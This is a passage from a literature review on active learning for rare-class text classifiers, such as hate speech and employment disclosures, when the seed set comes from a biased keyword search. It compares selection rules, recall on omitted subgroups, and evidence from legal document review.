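On AG News, random sampling would find only about five sports articles, but the classifier trained on its labels still recognised 56% of sports news. A few examples are evidently enough to learn much of a subgroup with such a distinctive vocabulary. Every rule selected sports and world news in roughly the same proportions as in the pool. DAL found far fewer articles from the class than least-confidence selection did, which lowered its precision. Version 2 of class-balanced DAL found 335 articles in the class and had an F1 of 0.72. On hate speech, where few of the comments that the classifier flagged were in the class, this version found only 55.

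The omitted subgroups made up 64% of the hateful comments remaining in the hate speech pool, 93% of those that DAL chose, and 39% of those that least-confidence selection chose. This is an example of the missed cluster effect in a pretrained model. Silcock and Löwe conclude that the classifier confidently placed the omitted subgroups outside the class, so least-confidence selection kept choosing comments like those in the seed set.

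That explanation seems incomplete. Least-confidence selection found about 27 comments from the omitted subgroups, more than three times as many as random sampling would, yet its classifier recognised far fewer of them in the test. It also recognised only 10% of the anti-Muslim comments, after training on about 90 of them. It found 5% of the class with the unbiased seed set and 6% with the biased one, compared with 55% and 54% for DAL and 35% and 31% for random sampling. Most of the difference between the rules on this task was therefore present even with the unbiased seed set.

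The comments scored near 0.5 may have been mostly near misses, such as hateful comments about groups outside the task. Training on hundreds of these could have made the classifier less likely to flag any comment. The published counts neither confirm nor rule out this explanation, but they suggest that least-confidence selection can fail on a rare and loosely defined class for reasons other than a biased seed set.

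### Why DAL may have succeeded where Core-Set failed

Core-Set and DAL both select documents unlike the labelled ones, without using predicted probabilities. Silcock and Löwe found that Core-Set chose few hateful comments, but the reason is not clear from their experiments.

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz offer the possible clue that Core-Set ignores how many documents lie in each region of the pool, so it over-selects from sparse regions. DAL should sample each region roughly in proportion to its number of documents. In a collection of social media comments, the sparse regions may contain mostly oddities, such as garbled text or comments in another language, which would teach the classifier little about hate speech. But Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz also point out that a preference for sparse regions could sometimes help.

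The two rules also used different embeddings. Core-Set averaged over all the words in a comment and scaled the result to a standard length. DAL used the unscaled numbers that feed directly into the classifier's final decision, which may separate hateful comments from others more clearly. Running both rules on the same embedding would show how much of the difference in their results comes from the choice of embedding.

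### How closely the experiment resembles a keyword search

The bias of the seed set mattered on only one of the two datasets, and it is impossible to tell from two datasets which property of a task causes the difference. Silcock and Löwe used only one classifier and one labelling budget, and their omitted subgroups are small. Of the 63 test comments, 26 are against Jews, 19 are against Christians, and the other 18 are spread over five groups.

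A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about keyword-matching bias is that its subgroups are religions, not ways of phrasing hate. A comment attacking Jews may contain the same insults as one attacking Muslims, so the classifier could recognise it by those words. A veiled threat may share no such words with the matched threats in a seed set, so the experiment could be easier than recovering implicit harm. However, it is harsher than most keyword searches in another way, because a real word list would probably find at least a few comments about every religion.

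### Random starting sets and the case for uncertainty

In an earlier and much larger study, *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about uncertainty-based selection. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts each. They mainly used FastText, a fast and fairly simple neural classifier, and selected the texts whose predictions had the highest entropy. With two classes, this gives the same ranking as least-confidence selection.

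They found that the choice of starting set hardly mattered. On a Chinese news dataset, runs from different random starting sets had 78% of their selected texts in common, compared with 81% for runs from the same starting set and less than 1% expected by chance. The selected texts were also spread almost evenly over the classes. Naive Bayes, an older kind of classifier, was less stable. On Yelp reviews sorted into positive and negative, its selections from different starting sets had only 16% in common.

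Prabhu and colleagues drew every starting set at random from datasets with classes of equal size. Such sets differ by chance, and none leaves out a large group of texts, whereas a keyword search leaves out the same documents every time. They also explicitly excluded cases in which new classes or new kinds of text turn up later, which is close to what an omitted subgroup would be for the classifier. Their result shows that uncertainty-based selection can be robust to random differences between starting sets. It doesn't conflict with Silcock and Löwe's results on hate speech, and it agrees with their results on AG News, which both teams used.

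*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with random starting sets on an imbalanced version of AG News. After 10% of the pool was labelled, accuracy averaged over the classes was 66% with random sampling and 75% or 76% with least-confidence selection, Core-Set and BADGE. The active-learning rules look almost interchangeable here, as they do in Silcock and Löwe's news experiment.

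### Spreading the labels over clusters

Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, tried to reduce bias by deciding how many labels each part of the pool should get. Their method divides the pool into ten clusters of similar texts and divides a separate set of labelled texts, the development set, in the same way. It then measures the classifier's accuracy A_i on the development texts in each cluster. Out of a batch of N labels, cluster i gets

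N × (1 − A_i) / Σ(1 − A_j),

where the sum runs over all the clusters. If the classifier is right 60% of the time in one cluster and 95% of the time in the other nine, the first cluster gets 47% of the batch. The method splits each cluster into as many smaller clusters as it has labels to spend there, and picks the text with the most uncertain prediction from each one.

With 100 to 300 labels and a BERT classifier, D-CALM scored higher than ordinary uncertainty-based selection in 32 of 40 comparisons across eight datasets. One dataset, CONAN, consists of hate speech labelled by the group it targets. After one round, ordinary uncertainty-based selection had chosen more than 25 texts attacking Jews but fewer than five attacking people of colour. D-CALM chose about twice as many texts attacking people of colour, and the classifier made fewer errors on them.

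These starting conditions are much easier than those after a keyword search. The groups in CONAN are the classes themselves, so the builder knows that they exist and has labelled examples of them in the development set of about 500 texts. Hassan and Alikhani's method uses this set to find where the classifier is failing. If the set came from keyword matches, it would contain no harmful texts that lack the keywords, and a cluster full of veiled threats could appear to have an accuracy of 100%. A random development set would avoid this problem, but at 1% prevalence 500 texts would contain only about five from the target class.

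### Subgroups that are rare but not missing

Other experiments use known subgroups that are scarce in the pool. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that least-confidence selection can favour such subgroups. In one test, a pretrained image model had to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training photographs showed the birds against the matching background. Least-confidence selection picked the mismatched photographs much more often than chance. It raised accuracy on them by an average of 25 points over random sampling, and matched random sampling's final overall accuracy with a fifth as many labels.

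The benefit was smaller with text. When a language model predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, least-confidence selection again chose more of the rarer examples, in this case reviews of rarer product types. Accuracy rose by about 1 point on average and by 2.5 points for the reviewers whose ratings the model predicted least accurately. In the image experiments, models without pretraining did no better, and sometimes worse, with least-confidence selection than with random sampling. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it makes features such as the background easier to separate from the bird.

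Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, are less optimistic about scoring documents or images one at a time. A classifier that has learned to rely on the background will be confidently wrong about many mismatched birds, so selecting examples by uncertainty will miss them. The researchers instead average the uncertainty over each source of data, such as a hospital or a camera, and label examples from the source with the highest average.

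The experiment used coloured digits, where colour predicted the class in most of the pool and the opposite class in 10% of it. The table shows how many labels each rule needed to reach a given accuracy on the group it handled worst. A dash means the rule never reached that accuracy.

| Selection rule | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 |
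| Core-Set | 379 | 646 |
| BADGE | 505 | — |
| Random sampling | — | — |

Scoring single images was still better than random sampling, which again differs from the hate speech result. A messaging service could try the same method with communities or languages as its sources. It would probably work less well for threats, because the method needs sources that differ in the kind of documents they contain. Its advantage shrank when Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed more of each kind of image into every source, and threats are likely to be spread thinly across most communities.

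### Starting without a keyword search

A builder might also avoid the biased seed set. *DEUCE* chooses the first documents using a pretrained language model, which predicts each document's class by filling in a blank in a sentence. It then selects documents that differ in both content and predicted class, favouring groups of similar documents whose predictions are uncertain. For a rare class, the result would depend heavily on those predictions. If the model doesn't recognise veiled threats, a varied seed set of 100 messages may well contain none.

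Selection rules may not be needed when labels are cheap enough. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy-based selection, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE on German TikTok comments that a language model had already filtered for relevance to immigration. Each run started with a balanced seed set of 30 comments and added 500 labels. None of the rules reliably did better than random sampling. This would be more surprising for a rare class, but about a fifth of the comments were hostile to immigrants, so a random sample of 500 would include around 100 of them.

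Hakimi and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 filtered comments for $28. Classifiers trained on those labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. Labelling the whole pool removes the risk that a selection rule will leave out a subgroup, but if the language model mislabels some kind of hostility, the classifier can learn the same error.

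## Experiments that start from real keyword queries

Silcock and Löwe decided in advance which religions to leave out of their seed sets, but the documents that a real keyword search misses rarely fall into such clear categories. Studies that start from real queries mostly report that active learning works well, but they seldom measure recall separately for documents that the keywords didn't match.

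### Four simple queries

In *Active Learning for BERT*, Ein-Dor, Halfon and colleagues (2020) wrote a simple query for each of four labeled collections. They wanted to imitate a user with a rough idea of the right words, and acknowledged that better queries probably exist.

| Target class | Prevalence | Query | Precision of the query | Share of the class it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts of fear | 14% | "fear", "afraid", "scared" or "scary" | 92% | 24% |
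| Questions about a location | 15% | "Where", "countr" or "cit" | 100% | 48% |
| Attacks in Wikipedia discussions | 12% | A capital letter followed by "!", as in "IDIOT!" | 48% | 8% |
| World news | 10% | Names of countries and territories | 32% | 42% |

The last column gives m, the share of the target class that contains a trigger word. A builder normally can't know this share. Even the best of these queries missed more than half of its class.

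Each seed set had 100 documents drawn at random from the query's matches, with their true labels. Ein-Dor and colleagues added 100 random documents from the rest of the pool, which they did not label but assumed were all outside the class. They then tested six selection rules and random sampling, each for five rounds of 50 labels, and repeated the experiment from five different seed sets.

At these prevalences, that assumption mislabels a noticeable number of documents in the seed set. For the Wikipedia collection, the first classifier would have learned from around 48 matched attacks labelled as attacks and 11 unmatched attacks labelled as harmless.

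These classifiers started with low recall, and usually with a lower F1 than classifiers whose seed sets contained a random sample of the class. After several rounds of active learning, the two groups had similar scores. With the keyword seed sets, the selection rules beat random sampling by an average of 4 to 8 points of F1, a larger gain than with random seed sets, and the improvement came entirely from recall. Ein-Dor and colleagues conclude that active learning helped BERT generalise beyond the biased sample.

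They reported recall only for the class as a whole, but the figures for m make it possible to say a little more. If overall recall is R, recall on the unmatched part of the class must be at least

(R − m) / (1 − m).

Only 8% of the Wikipedia attacks match the query (m = 8%), so a classifier with an overall recall of 50% would have found at least 46% of the unmatched attacks. For questions about a location, where m is 48%, a classifier with the same overall recall might have found only 4% of the unmatched questions. A classifier with high overall recall on the Wikipedia data must therefore have found attacks that the query missed.

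Those attacks may still be much like the ones the query matches. The query matches "IDIOT!" and misses "you are an idiot", but both contain the same insult, so BERT should have little trouble recognizing the second after training on the first. It might have much more trouble recognizing insults without slurs after training on examples matched by a list of slurs. The query for fear is closer to an ordinary keyword list, since someone can describe being frightened without using any of its four words. We would need separate scores for matched and unmatched accounts to see whether active learning found the unmatched ones.

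The classes were also fairly common. At a prevalence of 12%, labeling even 250 random examples would yield about 30 attacks, many of which would not match the keywords.

Ein-Dor and colleagues found no significant difference overall between any two selection rules. The rules included least-confidence selection and discriminative active learning (DAL), whose results differed widely in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment. DAL chose the most varied batches. The other rules tended to choose more redundant documents, especially when they started from a keyword seed set, but this made no clear difference to the final scores on these tasks.

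### One tweet in ten thousand

Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter*, worked with much rarer classes. They looked for tweets in which people said they had just lost a job, were unemployed, were looking for work or had just been hired, and for tweets offering jobs. They estimated that roughly one tweet in 10,000 discloses something of this sort. The team drew random samples of 200 million tweets each from the United States (in English), Mexico (in Spanish) and Brazil (in Portuguese), and used half of each sample as the pool and the other half for evaluation.

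For each of the five classes, they chose a handful of search patterns, such as "laid off" and "lost my job", and had online workers label 150 tweets per pattern. The English seed set had 4,524 tweets, of which 270 reported a recent job loss. They trained the first classifiers, again based on BERT, only on tweets that matched these patterns.

These classifiers looked excellent on seed tweets kept out of training. Tonneau and colleagues measured their AUROC, the probability that a random tweet from the class gets a higher score than a random tweet from outside it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the classifiers scored between 0.944 and 0.993 across classes and languages.

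To test the classifiers on ordinary tweets, the researchers ranked the 100 million evaluation tweets by score. For each class and round, they had people label 200 tweets spread from the top of the ranking to about the millionth place. The researchers then computed average precision by taking the precision at the rank of each tweet that belongs to the class and averaging those values. The table shows some of the results, where active learning used a rule called exploit-explore retrieval.

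| Class | AUROC on seed tweets | Average precision at the start | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, English | 0.965 | 14.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Just hired, Spanish | 0.980 | 7.1% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| Lost job, English | 0.959 | 35.1% | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| Lost job, Spanish | 0.944 | 0% | 49.1% | 42.8% |
| Looking for work, English | 0.980 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 97.7% |

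Some of the difference between the first two columns of scores comes from the measures used. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million tweets belong to a class, and that half of these score higher than 99.9% of all other tweets. AUROC could be very high, but those 5,000 tweets would share the top of the ranking with about 100,000 others, so precision there would be under 5%. Rarity can't explain all of the difference, though, because unemployment was just as rare after the first round, when average precision had risen to 83%.

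The gains were not always steady. For job loss in English, average precision fell from 91% after the first round to 39% after the third before it recovered. The Spanish job-loss classifier never performed well. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this class was hard partly because it was even rarer than the others, and partly because the job loss had to have happened within the past month.

### More keyword matches did not help

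Each round added 100 tweets for each of the five classes, or 500 in total. For English, Tonneau and colleagues also tried labeling the same number of extra tweets from the original keyword search. The results for unemployment show how much it can matter where the labeled tweets come from.

| How they chose new tweets | Average precision at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
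| More keyword matches | 14.5% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Least confidence | 14.4% | 40.9% | 84.0% |
| Least confidence, calibrated | 14.4% | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| Adaptive retrieval | 14.5% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| Exploit-explore retrieval | 14.5% | 82.7% | 85.4% |

No selection rule was best for every class. Adding more keyword matches was enough for job offers, which are so repetitive in form that the first classifier already had an average precision of 95%. Classifiers that started out poor stayed poor when trained on more keyword matches. Ordinary least-confidence selection was the least stable of the active learning rules because nearly all the tweets it chose were outside the class. Calibrating the scores first made it more stable.

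This is good evidence that labels from outside the search help more than further labels from inside it, but weaker evidence that active learning found new ways of talking about unemployment. The first classifiers probably flagged many tweets without a keyword wrongly, and much of the gain may have come from labelling some of those as negative. A fairer control would have added a few thousand random tweets to the seed set and treated them all as negative, as Ein-Dor and colleagues did with their random documents. At this prevalence that assumption would hardly ever be wrong, and no one would need to label the tweets by hand.

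### Looking at the top of the ranking

Adaptive retrieval picks the 100 tweets with the highest scores. Labelling tweets that the classifier is already confident about is still useful when a class is very rare, because the top of an early ranking is full of mistakes. Annotators find whatever members of the class are there and correct the classifier's most confident errors. The risk is that once those errors are gone, adaptive retrieval will keep returning the most typical members of the class.

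Tonneau and colleagues designed exploit-explore retrieval to reduce this risk. In each round and for each class, it works as follows.

1. Take the 10,000 tweets in the pool with the highest scores, and pick 50 of them at random. This is the "exploit" half of the batch.
2. List the ordered pairs and triples of words that occur in tweets, allowing any number of other words in between. "I am very happy" contains the pair "I … happy", for example.
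3. Work out the lift of each combination, which is its frequency in the top 10,000 tweets divided by its frequency in the whole pool.
4. Keep the five pairs and five triples with the highest lift, leaving out those used in the previous round and those that share a word with a stronger combination.
5. Pick five random tweets from the pool for each of the ten combinations. These 50 tweets are the "explore" half.

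The explore half runs a new keyword search using keywords drawn from the classifier. The tweets it returns don't need high scores themselves, so the search can find some that adaptive retrieval would never pick. A builder can also read the list of keyword combinations to see what the classifier has learned to associate with the class. However, every combination must already be common among the tweets that the classifier scores highly. If those tweets all use familiar language, the new keywords will be familiar too.

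The idea resembles the method of Velipasaoglu and colleagues, who restricted the pool to documents containing one of ten characteristic terms. They ranked all terms in the documents that people had already labelled by the chi-squared statistic, which is high for a term that is much more common in the labelled set than in the pool, and kept the top 100. From these they chose the ten that came closest to appearing in half of the labelled documents. In the news category GVIO, documents with one of these terms were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as documents in the pool as a whole. The classifier was wrongly rejecting most of these relevant documents, which is why the restriction raised recall.

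Taking terms from labelled documents relies on human judgement, but it can only find words in text that somebody has already read. Taking them from high-scoring unlabelled tweets may turn up words that appear in no labelled example, though some of those words will come from the classifier's mistakes.

### What the classifier learned in each round

The combinations chosen in the first round of exploit-explore retrieval show that the seed classifiers had learned to recognise people having a bad day. For unemployment they included "got a headache", "lost … voice" and "having … breakdown", and for job loss they included "broke … today" and "got … hospital". By the third round, the combinations for unemployment included "job hunting" and "got fired".

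Tonneau and colleagues saw the same thing when they read the English tweets chosen by each rule. Many of the early ones sounded like tweets about work but weren't, such as "I lost my …" followed by something other than a job. These became less common as people labelled them. When the researchers added only tweets that matched keywords, the classifier kept relying on tone.

Later rounds mostly refined the boundary of the class. People rejected tweets such as "lost my phone" and "@user got fired", which is about somebody else, and accepted variations such as "I need a freaken job". Adaptive retrieval returned so many of these variations that they made up most of some batches. Many would have matched the original search anyway, because one of its patterns was "need" followed later by "job". The explore half was better at finding words missing from the seed list, such as "quit" and "career".

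The researchers also tried to measure this widening directly. They used a separate language model to turn each tweet into an embedding E, and defined the diversity of the tweets they had found in a class as the average of

1 − cos(E_A, E_B)

over all pairs of tweets A and B, where cos is the cosine similarity. Diversity is near 0 if the tweets all mean nearly the same thing and rises as they differ more. For unemployment in English it went from 0.32 to 0.62 over eight rounds of exploit-explore retrieval.

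Diversity also rose to 0.58 in five rounds when the researchers only added keyword matches, even though the resulting classifier was close to useless. With adaptive retrieval, diversity reached 0.55. One reason may be that they pooled the tweets from every round so far, so the measure can rise just because the collection grows. The measure also has no fixed target. Two tweets that both contain "unemployed" can be about very different things, so a high average distance doesn't show that the search found any particular way of describing unemployment.

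A rough comparison offers better evidence for some classes. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how common each class was by multiplying each keyword's frequency by the share of its tweets that belonged to the class, then adding up the results. This estimate leaves out tweets that contain none of the keywords. For unemployment in Portuguese, it comes to about 7,500 of the 100 million evaluation tweets. After eight rounds, the classifier ranked between 29,000 and 65,000 tweets above the point where only half belonged to the class. If these figures are even roughly right, the classifier was finding many tweets that the keywords would have missed. In English, however, the estimate was about 21,600 tweets, and the classifier ranked only 6,200 to 17,000 above that point. The estimates are also uncertain because the researchers judged each keyword from a sample of just 20 tweets.

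They could not measure recall itself because their labels stopped at about the millionth tweet in the ranking. Any positive tweets that the classifier confidently scored as negative would be among the 99 million below it.

### Are there cheaper ways to improve a keyword list?

Active learning takes effort, so someone building a classifier might prefer to fix the keyword list instead. Wankmüller compared the options on German tweets about refugees, social media posts offensive to disabled people, and Reuters articles about crude oil.

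She gave keyword search an advantage by choosing keywords with a logistic regression classifier trained on all the labels, rather than asking people for them. She took the 50 words that best predicted each class and drew 100 lists of ten words from them, favouring the strongest predictors. She then tried two ways of improving on these lists without further labelling.

The first was query expansion, which adds the words closest in meaning to each keyword, as measured by word embeddings. This usually lowered F1, because the extra words brought in too many irrelevant documents. Embeddings trained on the German tweets themselves gave a colon as the closest match for "flüchtlinge" (refugees). Embeddings trained on far more text gave more sensible matches but could still miss the intended meaning. For example, "vegetables" was a strong keyword for posts mocking disabled people, but its closest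 matches included "carrots" and "potatoes". Automatic expansion follows a word's most common meaning, which is a serious drawback when people express abuse in coded language.

The second was a topic model, a program that sorts the words in a collection into topics and estimates how much of each document comes from each topic. A document counted as relevant if enough of it came from one to three chosen topics. Wankmüller tried about 1.7 million combinations of settings on each collection. The table gives the best F1 she found for keyword lists and topic models, and the average F1 for least-confidence selection with 1,000 labels.

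| | Refugee tweets | Posts offensive to disabled people | Crude oil articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.0% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Best list of ten keywords | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Best topic model | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Active learning, support vector machine | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Active learning, BERT | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The topic model worked only for crude oil, which has a distinctive vocabulary. No topic corresponded to contempt for disabled people, so no choice of settings could help. Active learning did best on all three tasks, even though its average result was compared with the best result of each alternative. However, BERT's F1 on the refugee tweets sometimes rose or fell by about 0.85 from one round to the next, so someone who stopped after a bad round might have ended up with a very poor classifier.

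Wankmüller also tested whether active learning did better only because it put more relevant documents in the training set. She copied the relevant documents in a randomly chosen training set up to 20 times, so that they made up about the same proportion as under active learning. The F1 of a support vector machine trained on this set barely changed. New relevant documents evidently improved the classifier in ways that copies could not. Likewise, copying threats that match the keywords should not make up for a lack of threats that don't match them.

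Each run in her experiment began with 250 random documents, so it does not show that active learning can recover from a keyword seed set. On her tasks, a random sample of that size would contain between 5 and 14 relevant documents on average. For a much rarer class, someone building a classifier would still have to search for a seed set.

### Asking people to search again

In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) argued that if people have to search for the first examples, they could also go on searching. They drew on their work for AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages so that advertisers could avoid pornography, hate speech and similar content. Such pages made up between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million of those the company dealt with. In their approach, which they called guided learning, people look for examples of each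 class using a search engine and their own knowledge, instead of labelling whatever the classifier selects.

In Attenberg and Provost's experiments, guided learning needed far fewer examples than least-confidence selection to reach the same quality. On a collection of web pages with one science page for every 10,000 others, neither random sampling nor least-confidence selection could reliably find a single science page in 10,000 labels. On a collection of newsgroup posts, least-confidence selection started well and then stopped improving for a long time. The scores of individual posts showed that the classifier confidently rejected whole groups of posts from the target class throughout. The classifier began to improve again only when it had run out of posts it was less sure about.

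They ask why researchers should switch to active learning instead of continuing with the process that found their first examples of a rare class. Most active learning experiments start from a small labelled set and leave that process unspecified.

The choice between having people search for examples and having them label those picked by least-confidence selection depends partly on cost. On the newsgroup data, the two approaches gave equal value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. Attenberg and Provost report that in practice they could get several hundred pages from a rare class at only about twice the cost of labelling the same number. They also tested a combination in which people search until the estimated improvement per unit of cost falls below a set level, and least-confidence selection then takes over. At the break-even price, the combination did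 better than either approach alone.

Attenberg and Provost simulated guided learning without real searchers, drawing examples at random from each class as if people could find every kind of hate speech equally easily. The simulation therefore has no keyword-matching bias. They call this a major limitation and warn that real searchers would favour some kinds of example. In their experience, fixed phrase filters were considerably more biased than people, and especially misleading because they skewed the test data too. They proposed steering people away from cases the classifier already recognises and towards unexplored parts of the class, but did not work out how.

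Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, used real queries instead of the idealised searcher. They asked five data scientists at Amazon how they would search for four kinds of customer review, and collected 15 to 25 queries for each kind. The queries for film and television reviews included "Oscar", "actress" and "re-watch". The researchers then simulated a user who labels up to 200 reviews in batches of ten and can search before any batch.

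The simplest strategy was to search only until the user had labelled two members of the class, then switch to the selection rule. This made little difference for classes that made up 25% or more of the reviews. It helped much more with film and television reviews, which made up 6.45%, because without a search the classifier often had almost nothing to learn from. Even with the search, only least-confidence selection produced a reasonably good classifier for that class.

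Levonian and colleagues also ran the idealised search from Attenberg and Provost's experiments, with equal numbers of examples drawn at random from inside and outside the class. Real queries did about as well, and sometimes better for film and television reviews. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the bias of long keyword searches. Two biased examples among 200 labels can do only limited damage, and F1 on the whole class would not show whether some kind of review was missing. The result does suggest that it is sensible to stop searching as soon as the classifier has enough examples to start with.

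Builders can misjudge their progress if they measure it on the labels they have collected. In the study, after 200 labels chosen by least-confidence selection, cross-validation on those labels underestimated F1 by more than 0.1 on three of the tasks. On film and television reviews, the rarest class, it overestimated F1 in every round.

### From slurs to implicit hate

All of these methods need people to label the new examples. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) describes an attempt to avoid most of this labelling by bootstrapping, in which a system adds examples from a large body of unlabelled text to its own training data. The system combines two learners. One collects slurs to detect explicit hate. The other uses a type of neural network called an LSTM to classify whole texts, so it can also pick up hateful phrasing that contains no slur.

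The system found 4.4 times as many hateful texts as classifiers trained on hand-labelled data. This was an early sign that a search for slurs could be a starting point for finding other kinds of hate. But the figure combines explicit and implicit hate, so the extra texts may mostly be ones that contain slurs. Bootstrapping also lacks the main safeguard of active learning, which is that people label the new examples.

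### Why these results look better than those on known subgroups

With least-confidence selection, Silcock and Löwe's classifier recognised only 2% of the omitted subgroups in hate speech. Ein-Dor et al. and Tonneau et al. used similar classifiers and found large gains with nearly every selection rule, but these results conflict less with Silcock and Löwe's than they seem to.

Much of the difference is probably due to what the researchers measured. A classifier can gain many points of F1 or average precision by improving on the kinds of text it already partly recognises, or by producing fewer false positives. The employment classifiers clearly did both. Silcock and Löwe scored the missing part of the class separately, but neither of these studies did.

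The texts missing from the seed sets were also more similar to the texts in them. Lower-case "idiot" is close to "IDIOT!", and "I quit my job" shares most of its words with "I lost my job". Low-confidence selection should do well here, as it did with the omitted sports articles in Silcock and Löwe's news experiment.

Prevalence matters too, but it can't explain everything. It was 10% or more in the experiments of Ein-Dor and colleagues and 1.34% in the hate speech experiment, but the employment classes were far rarer than either. It probably helped that those classes were narrow and their labels fairly clear. Hate speech against religious groups is harder to separate from other hate speech.

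The collections of Ein-Dor and colleagues are fully labelled, so anyone could settle the matter by rerunning their test and reporting recall separately for documents that match the query and documents that don't. The best place to start would be the Wikipedia attacks, using a list of common insults as the query instead of capital letters and removing most of the attacks to bring prevalence down to 1% or less. Each selection rule should also be run from a seed set drawn at random from all the attacks, to show how much the query contributes to any failure. A final control should add random documents, assumed harmless, to the keyword matches without active learning. If least-confidence selection raised recall on the unmatched attacks well above that control, and close to the level reached from the random seed set, the optimistic reading would be right. If recall rose only on the matched attacks,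 the gains reported so far would mostly be improvements on harm that the keywords could already find.

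## What systems in use have shown: legal document review and content moderation

Lawyers preparing for a large lawsuit may have to find nearly every document about an event among hundreds of thousands. This is much like finding threats among ordinary messages, but in legal work researchers have sometimes counted what a search missed. One such count took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

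### The recall that lawyers believed they had

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents that a company's lawyers were using to defend a lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned the requests into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request.

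Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests. Average precision was 79%, but average recall was 20%. Individual searches found between 3% and 79% of the relevant documents.

For most requests, fewer than 2% of all documents were relevant, so a useful sample of the whole collection would have taken too much reading. To estimate recall, the researchers instead drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had missed the documents. Relevant documents outside the sampled parts went uncounted, so true recall was probably even lower than 20%.

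The lawyers had little reason to suspect this, because they saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. A builder who tests a classifier only on messages that matched the keywords is in the same position. When the lawyers searched again themselves for five of the requests, their average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

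### Other words for the same thing

For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with some relevant names. Many of the documents they missed called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting alluded to it only with the opening "We all know why we're here". Word choice often depended on the writer's point of view. Critics wrote "accident", while people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write "unfortunate situation". The search therefore over-represented the critics and missed many documents by the people involved.

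For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that retrieved other relevant documents. In a third case, they started with "trap correction" and found that some writers called it "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". That led them to its inventor, who had written about it as the "Roman circle method", and then to reports of tests in another city, which used the name "air truck". They ran out of time and stopped after more than 40 hours of searching. Active learning similarly depends on relevant documents leading to others.

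Salton (1986) discussed the STAIRS study and listed standard ways to raise recall, such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms or related terms. STAIRS already let users supply synonyms. These methods would find documents containing "incident" if the user thought of that word, but they would not find the minutes that never named the accident.

The paralegals missed some documents because of unexpected vocabulary, and others because they often joined four or five terms with "and" to keep the number of results manageable. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each of five useful terms, a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing each one, and all these chances are independent. The search then has a 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, chance of finding a given relevant document. A list of trigger words normally joins its words with "or", so adding a word cannot lower recall. The 20%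 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much harmful text a moderation list would match, though the examples of missed wording apply just as well.

### Starting a review from keywords

Legal teams often use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier helps choose which documents people read. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman tested whether such a review should start from a keyword search or a random sample. They simulated eight reviews of collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Four were based on tasks from TREC, a public programme for evaluating search systems, and four on real legal matters.

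Their main method was continuous active learning. Reviewers labelled 1,000 documents drawn at random from the results of a keyword search, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels. The reviewers then labelled the 1,000 unread documents with the highest scores, the researchers retrained the classifier, and the cycle continued. For comparison, the researchers started the same method from 1,000 random documents. They also trained a classifier only on random documents and had reviewers read its ranking from the top.

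The table shows how many documents reviewers had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones. The last column assumes that they stopped training at the best possible moment, which they could only have known in hindsight.

| Task | Prevalence | Share of the class that the keywords match | Keyword seed set | Random seed set | Random training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
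| 201 | 0.34% | 44% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 56,000 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 74% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 87% | 6,000 | 637,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 49% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
| A | 0.36% | 55% | 11,000 | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 1.52% | 99% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 0.48% | 26% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 3.92% | 95% | 18,000 | 19,000 | 37,000 |

The keyword seed set did at least as well as the random one on every task. On task 203, the random seed set contained only two relevant documents, too few to start the process, so reviewers would have had to read most of the collection.

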